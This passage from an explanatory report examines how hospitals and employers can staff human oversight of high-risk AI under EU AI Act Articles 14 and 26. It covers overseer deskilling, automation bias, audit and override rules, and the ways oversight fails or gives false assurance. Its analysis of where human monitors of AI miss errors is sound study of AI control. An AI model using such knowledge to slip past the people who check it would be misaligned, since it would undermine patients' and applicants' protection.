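Neither group's rate after the AI was gone differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest how this could fit with the Polish result. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any loss may fade once people have to manage alone. That would not help the hospital, whose radiologist will keep using the scan reader.

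The Norwegian trial does not rule out skill loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is close to the Polish decline. They had also gained nothing from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their progress over about two years could have hidden a loss. Some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

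These studies measure task skill, in this case how well doctors find growths without AI, but not how well those doctors notice the AI's mistakes. It is reasonable to infer that losing task skill makes doctors worse at noticing mistakes, because more experienced readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments were better at resisting wrong suggestions. However, none of these studies followed overseers over time to test this.

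### Few errors to learn from, and lessons that expire

Daily work may not teach the radiologist what a course cannot, because the more accurate the system is, the fewer errors she can learn from. If she oversees 10,000 scans a year and the provider's test figures hold, the scan reader will raise about 206 false alarms but miss only about six tumours, and she may never hear about some of those misses. She will therefore learn far more from experience about false alarms than about missed tumours, and may become quicker to dismiss a flag.

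An overseer's early impressions of a system are also likely to be too favourable. A system that errs in 2% of cases has an 82% chance of getting its first ten right. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust in their system by having it get the first ten cases right. What she learns from one kind of scan may also not carry over to the next. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how generative AI can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks much the same.

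Frequent errors do not guarantee learning either. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out the overall error rate. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* therefore calls for ways to report and feed back errors, such as growths the AI missed, without adding much to doctors' work. A hospital that pooled confirmed AI misses from all its radiologists could show each of them more failures than she would find alone in years.

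What an overseer learns can also go out of date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether language models correctly apply rules that have exceptions. By July, models had largely stopped making the mistakes the researchers had documented in March. The researchers wrote 20 harder scenarios, and three of the four model configurations tested failed the same one. An overseer who had memorised the March mistakes would have spent her time checking answers that were now mostly right and had no warning of the new weakness. The settings also mattered. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right with a small amount of reasoning but missed one at its default setting, where it did not reason at length.

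### What training can do for each kind of competence

Task skill takes years to build, and the radiologist already has it when she starts to oversee the AI scan reader. A short course won't raise it much, let alone to the level of a system that outperforms the whole department. The hospital can protect her skill, for instance by having her read one scan in ten before she sees the system's output. At 10,000 scans a year, she would read 1,000 unaided, and those readings would also show whether her accuracy is slipping. None of the colonoscopy studies compared different amounts of practice, so the amount needed is unknown.

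System knowledge is easier to teach. The hospital can explain the scan reader's documented weaknesses in an hour, and it can have the display flag scans from patients with scarred lungs so she has less to remember. But someone has to discover the weaknesses before the hospital can teach them, and each update may require new training. Her skill at the task remains useful after an update, so it is her main protection while nobody yet knows how the new version fails.

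The evidence that task skill helps people resist wrong advice is fairly consistent, although it comes from small experiments with planted errors. There is less evidence that the system-specific knowledge the Act presumes helps, because most of the lessons researchers tested were about AI in general. The 2026 trial of case-specific warnings comes closest to testing this. The physicians in that trial had all taken a course beforehand, and they received the information when they needed it.

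## Whether deployers can comply when the system is the better expert

No training will make the radiologist as accurate as an AI scan reader that outperforms her whole department, so the hospital needs to know whether it can lawfully keep her as its overseer. There are three positions on this. The first is that the hospital can still comply, because the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and presumes that the overseer knows the system, which a less accurate expert can. The second is that a system nobody can effectively oversee fails Article 14(1), so the provider may not lawfully sell it and no training by the hospital can fix that. The third is that the hospital can comply formally, but that this compliance gives false assurance. Each position can be true for different systems and hospitals.

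### Proportionate oversight by a less accurate expert

Deployers can arguably comply because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 compares the overseer's accuracy with the system's. The radiologist can have the knowledge, skill and authority these articles presuppose and still make more errors than the scan-reading system. In the earlier model, a radiologist who intervened only on images from an older scanner cut the error rate from 2% to 1.3%, even though the system was more accurate than she was overall.

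Article 14(3) would only partly support a hospital that argued a better system needs less oversight. In the text published by the European Commission, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Accuracy is not on that list, but it affects risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. An update that halves the scan reader's errors makes harm less probable. But if the hospital responds by sending out clear readings without human review, it gives the system more autonomy, which calls for more oversight.

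This position also depends on where the system is weak and whether the radiologist does better there, and the hospital has to establish both for itself. A hospital that has measured neither may be complying, but it has no good reason to think so.

### A system that nobody can oversee

Article 14(1) binds the provider, so if no one could oversee a system effectively, the provider would breach it by selling the system for a high-risk use. The hospital could not fix this by training its staff, because the fault would be in the system. The argument is sound so far, but it is still unclear which systems it covers.

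A system does not belong in this group just because it outperforms people. Article 14(1) refers to "natural persons", so it concerns what suitably trained people with suitable tools can do. The scan-reading system meets the requirement if such people can find its weak areas and act on them.

A harder case is the later version that predicts lung cancer five years ahead from scans that look clear. Nobody can confirm a single prediction from the image, but people can check the predictions as a group. If the system gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, about 100 of them should develop cancer, and if 200 do, the system is underestimating the risk. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the system is in use, but the hospital would learn of this error only after five years, when the provider may well have replaced that version.

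Much then depends on what doctors do with the prediction. If a high score leads only to another scan in six months, a wrong score does limited harm, and the radiologist can override it for reasons unrelated to the image, such as the patient being too frail for any treatment. If surgeons operated on the score alone, a wrong score could lead them to remove part of a healthy patient's lung, and nobody could have caught the mistake. The provider decides the system's intended purpose, so it could make oversight possible by restricting the system to deciding who gets a follow-up scan.

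The argument therefore holds for a fairly narrow group of systems. They can do serious harm, nobody can check their individual outputs, and their errors are discovered too late for anyone to act on the pattern of errors.

A hospital that used such a system would also breach Article 26(2), whomever it assigned to oversee the system, if nobody could have the necessary competence. The hospital can normally rely on the provider's conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements, because it cannot repeat that work itself. It can no longer rely on the assessment once its own results show that its overseers miss serious failures.

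### When correction does more harm than good

A serious objection to requiring oversight of a more accurate system is that the overseer can add errors. When the radiologist could reverse any of the system's readings, she raised the error rate from 2% to 5.7%. A rule that made her do this would harm the patients it was meant to protect.

The reply starts from Article 14(2), under which oversight serves to reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Act requires that overseers be able to intervene, but it doesn't specify how many times they must do so. A radiologist who watches the system and lets its ordinary readings stand may be doing exactly what the Act requires. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the roles people play around AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) similarly say that much of effective oversight consists of watching and deliberately not intervening.

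Fundamental rights are a second reason not to judge oversight only by counting errors. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the discriminatory model was also the more accurate one. An overseer who corrected its discrimination might have made its predictions slightly less accurate while reducing a risk listed in Article 14(2). Oversight could therefore be justified even when it lowers accuracy, but the experiment is not evidence that oversight usually reduces discrimination, because the professionals in it did not prevent the discrimination.

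Neither point helps if the radiologist's overrides make patients worse off and protect nobody's rights. In that case Article 14(2) is a reason to control how she intervenes. Banning all overrides would go too far, because Article 14(4)(d) presumes that overseers can override an output "in any particular situation", and Article 26(2) requires them to have authority.

The hospital could instead require a second radiologist to agree before a reversal takes effect. If the system misreads 2% of 1,000 scans, the first radiologist would want to reverse 12 of its 20 wrong readings and 49 of its 980 right ones. If the second radiologist reads those 61 scans independently and agrees with 60% of the justified reversals and 5% of the unjustified ones, the two would correct about 7 wrong readings and spoil about 2 right ones. Total errors would fall from 20 to about 15, whereas without the second radiologist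 they would rise to 57. This result depends heavily on independence. If the same features misled both doctors and the second agreed with half of the 49 unjustified reversals, there would be about 37 errors, more than the 20 the system makes alone.

### Compliance that exists on paper

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the false-assurance argument in its general form. Green argues that people cannot do much of what such policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and public agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review.

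Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that overseers under the AI Act may lack competence or have bad incentives, so institutions should be designed to anticipate and guard against their failures. Laux and Ruschemeier apply this concern to Article 14(4)(b). They question whether the Act should only make overseers aware of automation bias or regulate the risk directly, and they want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI.

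The experiments with doctors and with hiring and banking professionals support Green's first claim fairly well where people could overrule a system whenever they disagreed, but less well where someone had decided in advance who would read what, as in the MASAI screening trial. His claim that oversight makes organisations accept bad systems concerns managers and buyers, whom those experiments did not study, but it is plausible. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, told IAPP that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once a human looks the results over.

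The hospital's own duty in Article 26(2) does not require oversight to reduce errors. A hospital could therefore meet its wording by assigning a qualified, well-trained radiologist and giving her full authority, even if she raised the error rate.

That defence weakens once the hospital has measured the radiologist's performance. The necessary competence is most plausibly the competence needed for oversight that serves the aim in Article 14(2). If a test shows that she makes four correct readings wrong for each wrong one she corrects, the hospital can hardly claim that she has that competence under its present rules. False assurance is therefore most likely where deployers don't measure how well their overseers perform, and the Act does not expressly require them to.

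Green's criticism is a reason to ask for evidence before buying a system. It is a weaker reason to remove the overseer afterwards, because somebody still has to stop the scan-reading AI if an update to the image archive makes it miss tumours.

### People who take part in decisions and people who watch them

Whether someone can oversee a system also depends on her role in its decisions. Baum and Laux distinguish two roles that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur. Some people are part of each decision, and the process produces no effective output without them. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate. They compare the other role to a switch, because it involves monitoring a process that runs on its own and being able to step in to change or stop it.

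A hospital can require a radiologist to accept each scan result before it goes out, or it can send results automatically unless she objects within an hour. In Baum and Laux's account, only the second role can amount to human oversight, and only if she is properly prepared and placed to monitor the system and substantially reduce its risks. A doctor who must accept every reading, and always does, takes part in the decision but does not oversee the system.

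The Act does not separate the two roles so clearly. The two-person rule for biometric matches makes both people gates, yet it is in the article on human oversight. Article 14(4)(b) specifically mentions systems that advise human decision-makers. Baum and Laux do not aim to interpret the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles, so the hospital breaks no rule by giving the radiologist both roles.

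But she then has to judge a process that she helps to run. Baum and Laux expect this to cause conflicts of role and interest, as well as automation bias. They also describe a subtler problem, using the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Over months of use, the system's predictions reshape the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still overrule an alert, but the clinician's judgement is a weaker check because the system helped to form it.

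Their remedy is to spread oversight over several people. The radiologist handles individual scans, someone else reviews patterns across many scans, and a third person checks that the hospital follows the law and its own rules. Where the radiologist has to be both gate and overseer, the hospital can also show her where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark, such as confirmed diagnoses.

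Any of these people can help the patient concerned only by intervening before the output takes effect. A monthly review can change only future readings. People can also set limits in advance, for example by excluding images from portable scanners, and Baum and Laux count this as a form of corrective control if someone inspects the results and can revise the limits. Their example is a car's automatic emergency braking, which no driver can correct in time but whose sensitivity someone can adjust. With the scan reader, a person has time to intervene, so a hospital that relied on monthly reviews alone would have difficulty satisfying the words "in any particular situation" in Article 14(4)(d).

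### What a deployer can do

A hospital, bank or employer has six main options, and it can combine most of them. The duties below come from the European Commission's text of Article 26.

| Measure | Duty it serves | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system only in tested conditions | Following the instructions for use, Article 26(1); relevant and representative input data, Article 26(4) | Errors within the tested conditions, and people outside them who get no benefit |
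| Monitor error patterns as well as single cases | Monitoring, Article 26(5) | The person harmed before anyone saw the pattern |
| Audit against later outcomes | Monitoring and informing the provider, Article 26(5) | Decisions whose results nobody ever learns |
| Combine domain experts with evaluation specialists | Competence and support, Article 26(2) | Findings that never reach the person who can stop the system |
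| Record the overseers' measured performance | Competence, Article 26(2) | Failures unlike those in the test |
| Decline to deploy | All the deployer duties, since they arise only with use | Errors that the better system would have prevented |

Limiting use of the system is the easiest of these measures and should come first. The duty on input data applies only as far as the deployer controls the data, but a hospital usually has some control because it decides which scanners feed the system.

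Audits take more planning. If the hospital had a panel re-read 1,000 randomly chosen clear scans, there would be a 54% chance that the sample contained no missed tumours, based on the miss rate in the provider's test (six in 9,600). Checking every clear reading against the patient's diagnoses over the next two years would find more missed tumours, though some of the tumours diagnosed will have developed after the scan. The hospital needs its records to do this. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short here because many missed cancers will be found later than that.

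Evaluation specialists, such as statisticians, can design the audit and notice when a change in the figures is larger than chance would explain, but they usually cannot read a scan. Article 26(2) uses the plural "natural persons", so a team can share the work, though it does not settle whether each member needs every kind of competence. The sensible reading is that each member needs the competence for their own part, and that someone must connect the parts. Even with competent people, the hospital's oversight is poor if a statistician who discovers a problem has to wait for the next quarterly meeting to report it.

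The hospital can use records of measured performance to show why it trusts its overseers. A practitioner writing for IAPP advises deployers to collect evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. The hospital could also record how often the radiologist reverses the system's wrong readings and how often she reverses its right ones, which would help show whether her oversight works. But if the results were bad and the hospital changed nothing, the record could be used against it in an investigation. Data protection law also limits what the hospital may do with the record, because it is data about an employee.

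A hospital that declines to deploy a more accurate system will make errors it could have avoided, and its compliance file will not show them. Suppose the radiologists misread 4% of scans alone and the system misreads 2%. Without the system, the hospital makes 20 more errors in every 1,000 scans. It should decline if it cannot limit a serious risk by other means, but not out of discomfort at being outperformed.

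### The scan reader

The hospital can check the scan reader's accuracy because biopsies and follow-up eventually show which readings were right. Before using the system, it can run the planted-error test on its radiologist and compare the system's readings with confirmed diagnoses from its own archive.

In the earlier example, the system is weak on images from an older scanner. Suppose the test confirms that the radiologist reverses 60% of the system's wrong readings and 5% of its right ones, both on those images and on all others. The hospital lets her reverse readings of the older scanner's images on her own, but requires a second radiologist to agree before she reverses any other reading.

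| Rule, per 10,000 scans | Errors on older scanner | Errors on other scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| She reverses readings only on the older scanner | 78 | 50 | 128 |
| She also reverses others if a second radiologist agrees | 78 | 56 | 134 |
| She reverses any reading she wants to | 78 | 493 | 571 |

Letting her override ordinary readings leads to about six more errors per 10,000 scans than forbidding it. That seems acceptable, because her power to override may be the only protection when the system begins to fail in a new way, and because the Act presumes that she has it. The figures again assume that the two radiologists judge independently.

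Under these rules the hospital would have a strong case that it complies with Article 26(2), even though the system outperforms the person it assigned to oversee it. She knows the system's weak area, has shown that she improves results there, and can act. The provider would also have a good case under Article 14 if the instructions for use disclosed the weakness and the display showed which scanner had produced each image.

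The case would be different if the hospital's audit had shown that the system also does badly on scarred lungs and the hospital had not told her. She would then lack knowledge she needs, and the hospital would be at fault. The case would also be different if she had 15 seconds per scan, because the hospital would be withholding the necessary support.

A tumour that everyone misses does not by itself prove a breach of either article, but it may trigger a duty to report. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to Osborne Clarke, the definition of a serious incident covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health. Since an incident need not be a malfunction, a missed tumour that delays treatment could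 qualify even if the system performed as the provider had declared.

### The hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and the vendor claims it predicts success at work better than recruiters do. The vendor measured success by managers' ratings of people its customers had hired. Those managers may have rated people like themselves more highly, and the ratings leave out everyone the customers rejected, so an applicant or a court need not accept the claim.

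The employer cannot estimate how many wrong rankings its recruiter reverses, because no list of wrong rankings exists. It is also unclear what it would mean for her to be as good as the tool. She can still find plainer errors, such as the tool treating a foreign degree as no degree or counting experience twice. A competent overseer therefore has to know the job and how the tool reads an application, so that she can find these errors.

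Discrimination is harder for her to see, since it often appears only across many decisions. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool shortlists 90 of the men and 40 of the women, or 15% and 10%. Each ranking may look defensible on its own, but if men and women had the same chance of being shortlisted, a gap at least this large would arise only about 2% of the time. The gap is a reason to investigate, for instance by resubmitting the same applications with only the names changed. It does not prove discrimination, because the two groups may differ in qualifications that the job requires.

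Some checks need data that employers were previously reluctant to use. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the Omnibus lets deployers process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they may not pass the data on to third parties.

Before using the tool, the employer should write down what it will treat as an error and which standard of fairness it will apply. It has to defend these choices itself, because they can't be settled by testing. Someone other than the recruiter should review the patterns, because she takes part in every decision by approving the shortlists. After a year with the tool, her idea of a good applicant may also be heavily influenced by its rankings.

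Applicants can do some of the checking themselves. Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell them when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. An applicant who learns that the tool ignored her degree can expose an error the recruiter missed, but one explanation will rarely be enough to show a pattern of errors.

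The employer can probably comply, but on a different basis from the hospital. It can show that its overseers catch factual mistakes and that it investigates unequal results, but it cannot show that the overseers make the rankings more correct and should not describe its oversight that way. The false-assurance criticism is strongest here, because a recruiter who approves every list leaves much the same records as one who checks each list. If the vendor will not disclose results for different groups or allow tests with altered applications, the employer should decline the tool.

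Paul Weiss notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a business that builds its own tool by configuring a general-purpose model for a listed use, such as recruitment, may become the provider. It would then have to meet the design duties in Article 14 as well as assign competent overseers.

### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

Device law requires an independent body to examine the scan reader before sale. The hiring tool gets no such examination, and its provider judges for itself whether people can oversee it. The recitals to the European Commission's Omnibus proposal indicate that, among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies.

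National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems after sale. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and for deployers in the same corporate group. National authorities still supervise other deployers. If the hospital used such a system, the AI Office could be judging whether people can oversee it while a national authority judged whether the hospital had assigned the right people. The two would have to cooperate to see the whole arrangement.

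Under Article 99, a provider that breaches Article 14, and thereby Article 16, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A private clinic with a turnover of €4 million would therefore risk at most €120,000, and a hospital company with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face a smaller fine or none.

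Authorities must consider all relevant circumstances, including the harm done, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and the technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A hospital that had tested its overseers and acted on the results could expect this to count in its favour. It should report those results honestly, since giving an authority misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

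Article 4 is not among the provisions with EU-wide maximum fines, but Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act by providers, deployers and other operators. The penalty a hospital risks for neglecting AI literacy therefore depends on national law, and may be a warning or another measure short of a fine.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to comply with the oversight duty or enforce it. The complaint overlooks the fines but is fair about the standard. The planned European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, has a prefix that marks it as a draft. Once the Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. That would help the scan reader's provider with Article 14, but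 it would not create a presumption that the hospital's radiologist is competent under Article 26(2). Paul Weiss points out that the new deadlines apply whether or not the standards are ready.

Guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines, as Paul Weiss describes them, cover which systems count as high-risk but do not settle how competent an overseer must be. The recitals to the Omnibus call for Commission guidelines by 1 August 2027 to help companies that deal with regulated products such as medical devices. Those guidelines should explain how to apply the Act together with product law, and may include little about overseers.

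No court or regulator has ruled under Article 14 or 26 on whether a deployer can comply when the system outperforms its overseers. Neither article applies before 2 December 2027, so no authority can have fined anyone yet for breaching them. For the scan reader, the first decision could not come before August 2028.
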